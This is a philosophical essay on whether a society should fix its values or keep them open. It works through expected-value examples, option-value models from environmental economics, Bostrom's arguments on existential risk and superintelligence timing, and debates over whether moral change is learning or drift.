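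People's attitudes often fall between these two. A man with no interest in gardening may still want a house with some ground, because he already values looking after things and can imagine coming to enjoy looking after plants. But he would not keep options open for a later self who enjoyed humiliating his neighbours. A society could likewise leave open the changes it can recognise as developments of something it already cares about, and guard against the rest. This seems sensible for one person planning a life, but a whole civilisation that did it would shut out any correct new value that nobody alive could recognise as worth having.

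Doubt about their own values can also give people who disagree a shared reason to keep the question open. Suppose one neighbour is 60 per cent confident in A and another is 60 per cent confident in B. Each puts the value of fixing their own view at 68, of fixing the other's at 52, and of finding out which is right before fixing either at 100, so both prefer to wait. If both were certain, each would want to fix their own view before the other could fix theirs.

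### When later generations may care more or less

*Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) tests the common assumption that we should leave later generations more of something if they might care about it more than we do. It models a planner who respects the preferences of successors but doesn't know what they will be. Later people may value nature more than we do because they better appreciate humanity's relationship to it, or less because their world is more artificial and they are pleased with that.

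In the first version of the model, society lives off a fixed stock of something like oil. Consuming it at a rate c gives utility u(c), each extra unit adding less than the last, and the planner discounts later utility. At some unknown date, tastes change once and for all. With probability q, the utility of consumption rises to (1 + α)u(c), and with probability 1 − q it falls to (1 − β)u(c). On average, the change multiplies utility by

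Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β).

If Γ = 1, for example because utility is equally likely to rise or fall by half, the planner should use the stock exactly as if tastes would never change. Let W(S) be the value of a stock S to people with today's tastes who use it as well as possible. Its value to successors is either (1 + α)W(S) or (1 − β)W(S), which averages ΓW(S). When Γ = 1, this average is W(S), so the planner faces the same problem as with unchanging tastes.

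A simpler case illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose two generations share 100 barrels of oil, there is no discounting, and utility is the natural logarithm of the number of barrels used. The first generation should use 100/(1 + Γ) barrels, which is 50 if Γ is 1. If the next generation's utility is equally likely to rise by a half or fall by a fifth, Γ is 1.15 and the first generation should use about 46.5 barrels.

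Beltratti and colleagues conclude that we have to believe later generations will, on average, care more about the environment, not just that they may. They attribute this to their planner being neutral towards risk in preferences, though averse to risk in consumption.

That conclusion doesn't extend to every irreversible choice. In the oil model, learning about tastes is worth nothing because it changes no decision, as with the preserved land that would yield either 11 or 13. Multiplying utility by a constant makes the oil matter more or less, but it doesn't alter the best rate at which to burn what remains, so both kinds of successor would burn it at the same rate.

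Suppose instead that successors would act differently. Wild land is worth 9 to the present generation and either 0 or 18 to the next, with equal probability, so on average tastes stay the same. Developed land is worth 10 to each generation, and development is permanent. If the next generation were sure to value wild land at 9, the present one should develop now, for a total of 20. But because the next generation's tastes are uncertain, the present one should wait. Preserving the land is worth 9 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 23, because successors who don't care for wild land can develop it. Here uncertainty about preferences is enough by itself to justify caution. The choice between A and B is more like this example than the oil example, because people who came to prefer B would want to build a different world.

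The second version of the oil model comes closer to such a choice. The stock is now something like a forest, which people enjoy having as well as using, and their enjoyment of having it may rise or fall. Successors who love the forest will stop cutting earlier than those who don't. Beltratti and colleagues find that the planner should always preserve some forest, but the amount may be more or less than if tastes were certain to stay the same. It is less when there is only a small chance that people will come to care more. They suspect, but have not proved, that being able to cut the forest down later if people don't love it is a reason to keep more of it now, much as people save more when they can put some of the money somewhere safe.

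Even the rule about averages depends on how people's satisfactions fit together. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004), in *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences*, criticise the earlier work for treating consumption and a good environment as separate sources of utility. In their own model, people want consumption more when their surroundings get worse, as a family might buy an air purifier because of smog. How careful the planner should be then depends on several things besides the average change in tastes:

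- how impatient people are and how readily they shift consumption over time
- how quickly nature recovers, and how clean it is to begin with
- how much people care about the environment now
- when the planner expects tastes to change.

If tastes will change at a known date far in the future, the planner should stay close to the ordinary policy for most of the time before then, so any extra caution that is justified in the near future should be slight. For values, this means we can conclude little about what we should give up for our descendants just from the possibility that they will disagree with us. We would also need to know what they could do differently, and when.

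### Designed contentment

The planners in these models wait to see what their successors will want, but decisions made today also shape what later people want. Economists call preferences endogenous when they depend on the choices under study. Ayong Le Kama's *Preservation and Endogenous Uncertain Future Preferences* extends the oil model by letting the chance of a change in tastes depend on how much of the resource remains. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) discusses the difficulty this creates for judging a large project by its effect on people's welfare. If a project changes what people want, it is unclear whether to judge it by their wants before or after.

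Suppose a town wants to turn its lake into a car park. It could do this now and disappoint the children who would have liked to swim, or it could first raise a generation to dislike swimming and then fill in the lake. Someone who counts only the preferences of later people must approve of the second plan, because nobody in the town will miss the lake.

This is the last row of the table, where fixing A also makes everyone prefer A. Openness then gains nothing, and if keeping the debate going lowers the score by even 5 points, designing the successors is better by 100 to 95. Now suppose the adherents of a third value system, C, want only a warm room and card games, and a future built on C is worth 150 by its own standard. Supporters of A and B might both think that future nearly worthless, but if only later people's preferences matter, the best policy is to make sure that later people hold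 C.

One reply is to ignore preferences that somebody produced by manipulation, but it is hard to say which preferences those are. All parents shape what their children want, and parents who read to a child every night in the hope that she will love books are usually proud of it. One plausible difference from what the town did is that the parents would be happy to explain their reasons to the child. But the people who grew up disliking swimming may see nothing wrong with how they came to dislike it. The test for manipulation therefore has to be based on something other than their preferences, and using such a test means giving up the idea that only those preferences count.

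A second reply is that if the town had left things alone, there would have been people who loved the lake. But those people never exist, or they exist with other tastes, so the town has frustrated no actual wish of theirs. The third row of the table seemed to support openness strongly because 40 per cent of the possible successors in it would prefer B. A planner who can choose which successors become actual can remove that support.

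So respect for later people's preferences supports openness only while we cannot control their minds. It offers the least protection when someone can both settle a society's institutions and shape what its members want.

### What people would value after reflection

A better standard might be idealised values, which are what a person would value if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them as well as possible. The people who dislike swimming might feel differently if they learned why their parents had raised them that way and spent a summer beside another town's lake. By this standard, both they and we can be mistaken about what we want, and we can say so without appealing to a moral truth independent of everyone's attitudes.

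However, we can't say what someone would value after ideal reflection without specifying the reflection. It needs a setting, such as a quiet house with every book, any adviser the person asks for, and as much time as they like. It also needs a method, which covers what to read first, which experiences to try, how much to trust a strong intuition against a clever argument, and when to stop. People could reasonably make these choices differently, and the results may depend on them. Two exact copies of a judge, reflecting in separate houses, might reach opposite conclusions about loyalty and fairness because one started with novels and the other with economics. The judge's idealised values would then be under-defined, meaning that no single set of values counts as what the judge would hold after reflecting.

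Suppose a woman has a 60 per cent chance of ending up with A if she reflects and a 40 per cent chance of ending up with B. How much she gains by staying open depends on what those chances mean. They could mean that she would reach the same answer however she reflected, but doesn't yet know which. Then she can be wrong, and she gains 32 by waiting to find out. Or they could mean that she would reach A in 60 per cent of equally good attempts and B in the rest. In that case there is no single answer for her to discover, and if she regards either result as an acceptable version of her own values, she might as well settle on A today.

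Most people are probably somewhere in between. Reflection might rule out some values that now tempt them and leave several acceptable. If every version of the woman's reflection led her to reject C, but some ended in A and others in B, she would have good reason not to make C permanent and no strong reason to delay a choice between A and B. People who defend openness by appeal to idealised values should therefore expect it to be worth most early on, when there are still obvious mistakes to find, and less once the remaining options are all defensible.

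Reflection doesn't reliably end by itself. Someone who refuses to form any conviction until they have seen every argument may never form one. At some point they have to commit to certain principles or ways of reasoning, and the process of reflection doesn't determine when. Postponing that decision is also a commitment, because it means trusting the outcome of the process more than one's present convictions. This is wise for people who know they have understood little of the subject, but less obviously wise for someone who has studied the alternatives for thirty years and is sure of what they care about.

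### What moral realists and anti-realists can each say

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes or wants. Anti-realists deny this. The case for openness is simplest for a realist who is unsure which moral claims are true, because whether A is right is then an unknown fact, much like the landowner's. The realist also has the clearest objection to designed contentment. If B is right, a world where everyone is delighted with A is still worth only 20. Making everyone prefer A doesn't change the chance that A is right, so fixing A is still worth 68.

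Realism alone doesn't justify keeping values open, though. A realist who is certain of A has no more reason to keep them open than anyone else who is certain. A realist who thinks nobody can discover the moral truth would expect no gain from learning. Even if people can discover it, their descendants' values may drift for other reasons. Good's theorem that free information can't lower expected utility doesn't cover that drift, because it applies only when someone learns a truth.

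Anti-realists can say that people today may be wrong about what they would value after reflection, though not about an independent moral truth. This possibility supports openness to the extent that those idealised values are well defined. Anti-realists can also value openness for its own sake. One who cares that people think for themselves may be appalled by the town that raised its children to dislike swimming. Her objection stands even though those children won't share it, just as her objection to cruelty stands when cruel people don't share it. But she is judging the town by her own standard, and can't claim that the townspeople have overlooked a reason that applies to them whatever they care about.

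If well-informed people who reasoned carefully from different starting points kept arriving at the same values, that would be some evidence for realism, since it would suggest there was something for them to find. If they instead settled into several stable camps that understood each other perfectly well, it would be more natural to conclude that several answers were defensible. Nobody has yet seen the end of such a process, so a person who is unsure which values are right has reason to be unsure about realism too.

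How much people who are unsure about moral realism should value openness depends on how attached they are to their present values. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that there is a moral truth to find. If there is, she is 60 per cent confident that it is A, and she expects later people to discover it, so she gains 32 points on average from openness. If there isn't, she still cares about A, and she loses 32 points on average because there is a 40 per cent chance that later people will move to B. Assuming that a point counts the same in both cases, she should be indifferent between fixing A and leaving the choice open. A man with the same doubts but no attachment to A loses nothing if there is no truth to find, so he gains 16 points on average from openness.

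## How much should be given up now to keep values open?

The example so far has assumed that society loses nothing by keeping the choice between A and B open, and that later people will find the right answer if there is one. In practice, a society that delays acting on its best guess will usually lose something, and its successors may study the question for generations and still get it wrong. The person who is 60 per cent confident in A, for whom fixing A now is worth 68, can again illustrate what openness is worth under these conditions.

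### Two meanings of a worse expected value

Suppose keeping the choice open means giving up 10 points. An analyst who forgets that people might learn will assume they build on A anyway, and will value openness at 68 − 10 = 58. An analyst who expects them to find out which system is right will value it at 100 − 10 = 90. Someone who defends openness as "worse in expectation, but worth it" may mean only that it looks worse to an analyst who ignores learning. In that case they aren't giving up any expected value, because ordinary expected-value reasoning favours openness once the mistaken 58 is corrected.

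Now suppose that openness requires giving up 40 points. It is then worth 60, which already includes the value of everything people will learn. That is less than 68, so openness is worse even with its option value counted. Adding 32 points for flexibility would count them twice, since the 60 was calculated from the 100.

### How reliable the learning must be

If people are certain to learn which system is right, keeping values open is worth giving up as much as 100 − 68 = 32. Suppose instead that they hold a long public inquiry with an 80 per cent chance of picking the right system, whichever one that is.

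- The inquiry picks A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The chance that A is right is then 0.48/0.56, or about 86 per cent, so people build on A.
- It picks B with probability 0.44. The chance that B is right is then 0.32/0.44, or about 73 per cent, so people build on B.
- They therefore follow the inquiry in both cases and are right 80 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84.

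It is worth giving up as much as 84 − 68 = 16 for this inquiry. It is worth giving up nothing for an inquiry that is right only 60 per cent of the time. If that inquiry picked B, the chance that B is right would rise from 40 per cent to just 50, which is no reason to prefer B. With an accuracy of 55 per cent, the chance would rise to 45 per cent and people would still build on A. An inquiry with an accuracy between 50 and 60 per cent never improves on the choice they would have made without it.

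In general, the inquiry is worth 80 × (p − c) points, where p is its accuracy and c is people's present confidence in the system they favour. If p is no greater than c, it is worth nothing. If people were 90 per cent confident in A, even a perfect inquiry would be worth only 8 points, and the inquiry that is right 80 per cent of the time would be worthless. So people should give something up to keep values open only if they expect the inquiry to be more reliable than their present judgement. This is hard to establish in ethics, because nobody can check how often past inquiries got the answer right.

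Learning also takes time. Suppose the inquiry starts with a 50% chance of error, this chance halves every 50 years, and we lose 0.1 points for each year we wait.

| Years of waiting | Accuracy | Value before the cost of waiting | Value after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 68 | 68 |
| 10 | 56% | 68 | 67 |
| 50 | 75% | 80 | 75 |
| 100 | 88% | 90 | 80 |
| 150 | 94% | 95 | 80 |
| 200 | 97% | 97.5 | 77.5 |
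| 400 | 99.8% | 99.8 | 59.8 |

The best wait is about 124 years. A ten-year pause is worse than none, because the inquiry takes about 16 years to become more reliable than people's present confidence in A. Four centuries is far too long. These figures are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. If each year of waiting meant giving up a tenth as much, the best wait would be about 290 years.

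There are few empirical estimates of the value of waiting, even for forests and lakes. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In another study, researchers asked 158 people about improving the water of Clear Lake in Iowa. Their answers implied that they would want compensation for committing now rather than a year later, when they would know more, equal to over three-quarters of what they would pay for the improvement. The gain from waiting can therefore be small or large, and nobody has measured it for human values.

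### Playing safe

Anyone who would accept a real loss of expected value needs some other principle to justify it. The most familiar is the precautionary principle. In its mild form, people shouldn't wait for full proof before taking reasonable steps against serious or irreversible harm. This doesn't require giving up expected value, since a reasonable step is presumably one whose expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

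A stronger form is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is most plausible when nobody can trust the probabilities, one option risks disaster, and people could live quite happily with the safe one. If fixing A turns out to be a mistake, the future is worth 20. If people instead wait until they are certain to know the answer, and waiting lowers the future's value by 50, the future is worth 50 whatever the answer is. By waiting, they give up 18 points of expected value and rule out the disaster. Under this rule, waiting would be justified even if it lowered the future's value by as much as 80.

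The rule supports giving something up for an inquiry only if the inquiry is certain to be right. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, the worst outcome of waiting is that people give something up for the inquiry and still build on the wrong system. That outcome is worth 20 minus what they gave up, so under the rule they should give up nothing. The same would be true if the inquiry were right 99.9 per cent of the time, and it is hard to believe that so small a chance of error should matter so much.

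Playing safe is also difficult because a choice that seems safe may be wrong on some moral views. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) illustrate this with vegetarianism in *Moral Uncertainty*. Some philosophers had thought vegetarianism was the safe choice because no moral view seemed to forbid it. But on some views it is good to create happy lives, and buying beef from well-kept cattle leads farmers to raise more of them. A vegetarian diet may also cost extra money that could save human lives. If saving a life costs $3,200, an extra $1.53 a week for forty years is enough to save one. They still think that almost any reasonable view will count against eating factory-farmed chicken. Precaution therefore works best where nearly all plausible views agree about which choice is the dangerous one.

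Moral views disagree about keeping values open. If one view condemns slavery and another permits it, a society that allows slavery while it decides between them is taking a grave moral risk, and the people enslaved in the meantime will never get those years back.

### Aversion to risk and to unknown probabilities

An insurer can rely on averages because it sells thousands of policies. Humanity has only one future, so it seems reasonable to give up some expected value for a smaller chance of a very bad outcome. Economists represent this attitude by counting each extra point for less than the one before. If we use the square root of each outcome, fixing A scores 0.6 × √100 + 0.4 × √20 = 7.79, the same as a guaranteed 60.7 points. A cautious person should therefore be willing to give up as much as 39.3 points for perfect learning, which is 7.3 more than expected value alone would justify.

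However, the same person should give up slightly less for the inquiry that is right 80 per cent of the time, about 15.4 points instead of 16. Losing those points hurts most when the inquiry's result is wrong, because the future is then already poor. So aversion to risk supports openness only if openness makes the future safer, and a society that waits may lose something by the delay and still end up with the wrong values.

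Another worry is that the figure of 60 per cent for A is too precise. Perhaps the most anyone can say is that the chance is between 30 and 90 per cent. A person who dislikes unknown probabilities might judge each option by its lowest expected value within that range. Fixing A then scores 44 and fixing B scores 28. The 80 per cent inquiry still scores 84, because it is equally reliable whichever system is right, so it would be worth giving up as many as 40 points for it. If the inquiry meant giving up 30 points, this person would choose it, although someone who trusted the figure of 60 per cent would expect to lose 14 points by doing so.

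This is probably the best of the cautious arguments for openness, but it depends on knowing how reliable the inquiry is, and we seem to know even less about that than about A and B. If the inquiry's accuracy could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, the lowest score from following its verdict is 60, and the most it could be worth giving up falls to 16. If the accuracy could be as low as 30 per cent, the lowest score is 44 and there is no reason to give up anything.

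### The right of later people to decide

Someone could argue that each generation has the right to choose its own values, just as a grown woman has the right to choose whom she marries even if her father is a much better judge of character. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and that a constitution should lapse after nineteen years. On this view, people today should leave values open even if they expect their successors to learn nothing and choose worse.

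Whether this lowers expected value depends partly on what we count as valuable. If a future is better when people live by values they chose, the score for fixing A left that out, and openness may not be worse. But if the right limits what present people may do regardless of the results, respecting it can mean accepting lower expected value. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) leaves aside whether a great future must also come about through a just or legitimate process, so its case for keeping options open doesn't depend on such a right.

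The main objection is that the daughter chooses only for herself, whereas a generation that inherits the choice also chooses for its minorities and for everyone born later. If each generation has the right to fix values permanently, the first to use that right takes it from all the others. If no generation has it, people today must protect at least one rule, the ban on fixing values permanently, from their successors' wishes. The right to decide is therefore a good reason to limit what each generation can do to the next, but a weaker reason to leave everything open. It also doesn't determine how much people alive now should have to give up.

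### What a very long future adds

People who would wait for centuries usually think of what we would give up as a delay, which looks tiny beside the whole future. The best-known argument of this kind, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), is about survival. Bostrom conservatively estimated that each of the ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, so every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

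Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying. By existential risk he means the risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out, or that something will permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years. If our future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of it, which is as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk of losing all of it. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being should therefore accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

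In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argued that we may not yet know what would count as a great outcome, or even be able to imagine it. He concluded that there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it.

In the A/B example, the argument can justify very long delays. If the future will last a billion years, a thousand-year delay loses less than a ten-thousandth of a point, and an inquiry that is right 80 per cent of the time would be worth a delay of 190 million years. But an inquiry that is right 60 per cent of the time or less is still worth nothing, however long the future lasts. The argument also doesn't help with losses that last as long as the future does. If the arrangements that keep values open made every century 20 per cent worse, the inquiry would be worth 84 ×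 0.8 = 67.2, and fixing A would be better whether the future lasted a thousand years or a billion.

The argument also depends on counting people who will exist only if things go well. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about people who exist, or will exist anyway, has more reason to want faster technological progress. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) applies this reasoning to AI that far surpasses human ability. About 170,000 people die every day, and people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching it at once would then give people longer lives on average than never launching it, unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 per cent, since (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is about 40.

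When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Very slow progress often favours launching AI earlier because waiting adds little safety, just as it isn't worth waiting for an inquiry that has no hope of succeeding. His paper doesn't address which values are right, and it deliberately leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He isn't neglecting the interests of existing people, since he is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

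Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, about 14 years, so that the world can prepare. If one in forty of the people now alive died each year, about 70 per cent would live to the end of the delay. Suppose that only people now alive counted, and that a cure for ageing had to wait until the choice between A and B was settled. Perfect learning would then be worth about 70, barely more than the 68 from fixing A at once, and the 80 per cent inquiry would be worth only 59. Someone who also counts people living over the next billion years would find the same delay trivial.

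### Survival or open values?

Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that following this rule may close off values that ought to stay open. They imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also permanently reduce moral and cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

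Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with x for the proposed action and b for carrying on as before. The change in expected value is

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

If the future without the government would be worth 100, this comes to 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. A follower of Maxipok counts only the gain of 1 from greater safety, and so supports the government.

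Ignoring the rest would be reasonable if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy and examine three reasons to believe it.

There would be little need to protect openness if any society good enough to survive gradually found its way to the best future, because later people would correct our mistakes. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind.

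Another objection is that there might be a low limit to how good the future can be, so that any large, happy society would be close to it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that there is no comparable limit to how bad suffering could make the future. If some groups produced a great deal of suffering, the future could be anything from fairly good to terrible.

Finally, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make nearly every other future worthless by comparison. They are undecided about this, but point out that different groups could divide the resources. The future would then achieve a share of the best outcome equal to the share of resources held by groups that chose the best use.

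These replies are persuasive against a strict rule, though Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb. One reader of *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, suggests the weaker claim that most lock-ins taking us away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of their value. If so, fixing the wrong values would itself be an existential catastrophe, and Maxipok would favour openness. In the A/B example, if the wrong system produced a future worth 5 instead of 20, fixing A would be worth 62 and perfect learning would gain 38. Another reader thinks that America, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on anything that locks in particular values, or even a way of deciding. This is a good practical reason to put survival first, though it should be easier to agree to postpone a decision than to make one.

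MacAskill thinks there may be more to gain from improving the quality of the future than from making survival more likely. In *Better Futures* he supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the century, and that if it survives, the future will be only 10 per cent as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would then gain 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, while making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would gain 0.8 × 90 = 72 per cent. He accepts that the quality of the future is probably also harder to influence than survival.

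### Tiny chances of learning

If the future is long enough, even a very small chance of learning seems to justify a long delay. Suppose an inquiry has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing whether A or B is right, and otherwise reveals nothing. Its expected gain is 32 millionths of a point. Over a billion years, that gain would justify a delay of about 470 years. Few people would ask twenty generations to wait for an inquiry that will almost certainly fail.

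But a delay also brings a tiny chance of disaster, and if it raised the risk of losing the whole future by even one in two million, the expected gain would disappear. Nobody can measure either probability well enough to say which is larger, so the calculation doesn't support a 470-year delay. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises arguments about existential risk for ignoring background risk, the other dangers that people will still face. If humanity had a one-in-five chance of dying out in every century to come, it could expect only about four more centuries, rather than the billion years used to justify the delay.

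A more general solution is to put an upper limit on how good a future can be. A given sacrifice is then unjustified if its chance of success is small enough, however good the future it aims for. MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge this advantage but think such limits have strange consequences. What we should do today could depend on how happy ancient societies were, or on whether there are aliens. And if the universe already contains an enormous population, anything we do changes its total value only slightly, so someone who believed in a limit would act almost as if there were none.

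We could instead ignore very small chances, but that has its own difficulties. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every theory must do one of three things: sometimes favour giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one, allow people to pass up a gain of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that X must be better than Z whenever X is better than Y and Y is better than Z.

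Uncertainty about values makes the problem worse, because there is no obvious limit to how much could be at stake. MacAskill and Assadi consider someone who thinks the best use of resources might be a thousand times better than ordinary uses. This person should also allow some chance that it is a hundred thousand times better, or ten billion times. If those chances shrink more slowly than the stakes grow, the expected value has no upper limit, and any chance of discovering the best use would justify any sacrifice. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that the method of comparing moral views gives too much weight to extreme ones.

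People who want to keep values open would do better to show that there is a substantial chance of learning which values are right. A one-in-five chance of finding out for certain whether A or B is right is worth 6.4 points, which would justify giving up a moderate amount now even if the future were quite short.

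## Is open-ended value change learning or drift?

Keeping values open is worth making sacrifices for only if later people will judge better than people do now, not just differently. Values have changed enormously over the past three centuries, and the causes of those changes are some guide to what will happen next. If values changed because people learned, through argument or experience, their descendants may well learn more. But values might instead have drifted as circumstances changed, or the values that spread might just have been those that helped their holders compete. Such selection is also drift, but it pushes values in a particular direction.

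### Learning by argument

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks moral history looks like learning. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Testing Moral Progress*, Huemer points out that attitudes to slavery, torture, democracy, votes for women and racial segregation have all moved in the same direction, over centuries and in nearly every country. He argues that we should expect this if there are moral truths that people can gradually discover.

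Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, also philosophers, describe in detail how people might discover them through what they call consistency reasoning. A woman who would never let anyone sell her own child, but sees nothing wrong with the sale of an African child, may learn that African parents grieve just as she would. She then has to find a difference that matters between the two cases or give up one of her opinions. Kumar and Campbell think that this kind of reasoning, combined with more accurate beliefs about other people, helped end slavery and reduce homophobia.

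Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examined the evidence for this account and others like it. They concluded that nobody knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. The experiments that Kumar and Campbell cite concern the order in which people judge imaginary dilemmas. In one, participants rated two ways of causing one person's death to save five: by direct physical contact and as a side effect of something done at a distance. Reading about the physical case first shifted their rating of the other by an average of half a point on a seven-point scale. People who stopped believing that slavery was just must have changed their minds far more than that. Small shifts could add up if people reason often and the shifts last, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has followed people through daily life to test this.

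The historical evidence has other gaps. Suppose that in some country more people learned how slaves lived, and more people came to oppose slavery. To show that the knowledge changed their minds, a historian would need to establish that the people who learned the facts were the ones who came to oppose slavery, that they learned the facts first, and that nothing else, such as rising incomes or pressure from neighbours, caused both changes. Rehren and Blunden know of no historical case with the data to do this. Contact between groups does seem to reduce prejudice, but psychologists have found that it works mainly by making people less anxious and more sympathetic, and less by teaching them facts.

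Some of these criticisms matter less for the value of waiting than for Kumar and Campbell's theory. Rehren and Blunden ask only whether large numbers of people reasoned their way to new beliefs. If a few people reasoned well and everyone else copied them, society would still have learned something, as long as people tend to copy those who reason well. A man who visits a slave ship and is so distressed that he changes his mind may also be responding to evidence, even if he never compares two cases.

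### The case of abolition

Agnes Tam, whom Rehren and Blunden quote, argues that British abolitionists succeeded because they gave Britons compelling reasons to redefine what British honour required. The historian Christopher Brown thinks ideals alone were not enough. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that it doesn't take much moral insight to see that slavery raises deep ethical problems. Greek and Roman writers defended slavery, so somebody had presumably questioned it by then. In the sixteenth century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered. Enslaved people had always tried to free themselves. Yet Brown knows of no organised movement to abolish slavery itself before the eighteenth century.

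If the main objections were so old, a new argument probably didn't make the difference. Brown thinks abolition also had to seem useful to important people. According to *Moral Capital*, a Revolution 250 Podcast episode about his book of that name, one use was that opposing slavery let Britons restore their moral standing around the time of the American Revolution. He thinks abolition was very unlikely given how profitable slavery was, and he knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided it had had enough. He stresses that nobody can prove what would otherwise have happened.

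If Brown is right, we can't assume that values will improve just because people leave them open. The people who knew most about slavery were the enslaved, and the people with the power to abolish it had little reason to listen to them. A society could keep its values open for centuries without acting on what some of its members already knew. That doesn't make abolition a mistake, since people can reach the right answer for poor reasons. But people who wait for values to improve can't count on national pride happening to favor what is right, as it did in Brown's account.

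### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try different "experiments of living", so that everyone could see in practice what each way of life was worth. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has applied this idea to Britain's abolition of slavery. Rehren and Blunden list her view, that people discover by trial what kinds of society are possible, among the rival explanations of moral progress. It would explain how people could learn something new even though the arguments were old. If someone predicts that families will fall apart once women can vote, other people can check as soon as one country has let women vote.

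A way of life is harder to test than a prediction because trying it can change the people who judge it. Suppose a man joins a commune that shares all its property and reports ten years later that sharing is better than owning. He knows things about sharing that outsiders don't. But he has also spent ten years among people who praise it, which may have changed his values whether or not sharing is better. His report would be more convincing if members could easily leave and most of them stayed, or if people who had lived both ways usually agreed with him.

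### Hanson's case for drift

Hanson claims that nobody can point to specific arguments that changed many people's moral views in recent times and would also have persuaded our ancestors. In *Testing Moral Progress*, he describes what we should see if people were learning moral truths rationally:

- Views should change fastest when people are gaining the most new information or doing the most thinking.
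- People should learn from what others around the world believe, so learning can't explain much of the difference between countries at any one time.
- Nobody should be able to predict which way their own views will move. A rational person who knew they would be more confident of something next year would be more confident of it already.

Hanson thinks increasing wealth explains the evidence better. Rich countries tend to share a set of values, and other countries move towards those values as they get richer, with sudden jumps in wealth bringing sudden shifts in values. Within a country, the people who hold these values most strongly are no richer than anyone else, so what matters seems to be the wealth of the whole society. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue that discusses Hanson's reply to Huemer, compares moral change to fashion. Ornate clothes went out of style once the middle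 class could afford them, without anyone having to discover that plain clothes were correct.

Hanson's objection to steady trends is weaker than it looks. When the person who is 60 per cent confident in A consults the inquiry that is right 80 per cent of the time, their confidence ends up at either 86 or 27 per cent, which averages out to 60, as Hanson's argument requires. But if A is right, the inquiry will probably favour A, and their confidence will rise to 74 per cent on average. An onlooker watching many people learn the truth about many questions would therefore see steady trends towards it. New ideas also spread slowly, so even a sudden discovery can change public opinion gradually.

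The evidence about wealth is a more serious challenge, but it doesn't rule out learning. Wealth pays for schools, travel and time to think. Rehren and Blunden suggest that people with fewer worries may care more about other groups and take more interest in learning about them. Hanson may be right that wealth starts the change in values, but we would still need to know whether it changes people's values directly or by helping them learn things.

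### When cultures stop failing

Hanson also thinks drift has become dangerous. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures stay well suited to their circumstances only if there are many different cultures, the bad ones fail, and neither circumstances nor values change too fast. He compares this to a car, which will leave the road if it goes too fast for the driver to see and react to the bends.

Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed those that did badly. Since then, most of these have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then, Hanson thinks, into a single one that elites share everywhere. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, cultures hardly ever die, and people admire activists who push for big changes. Some of the resulting drift is random, but some is predictable, because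 people who are rich and safe return to the habits of our foraging ancestors, with more travel and leisure and less work, religion and fertility.

His main example is low fertility, where he considers his argument most plausible. He expects the world's population and economy to peak soon and then decline, while small religious groups such as the Amish come to dominate within a few centuries. The Amish double in number about every twenty years, a rate that would multiply their population about a thousandfold in two hundred years.

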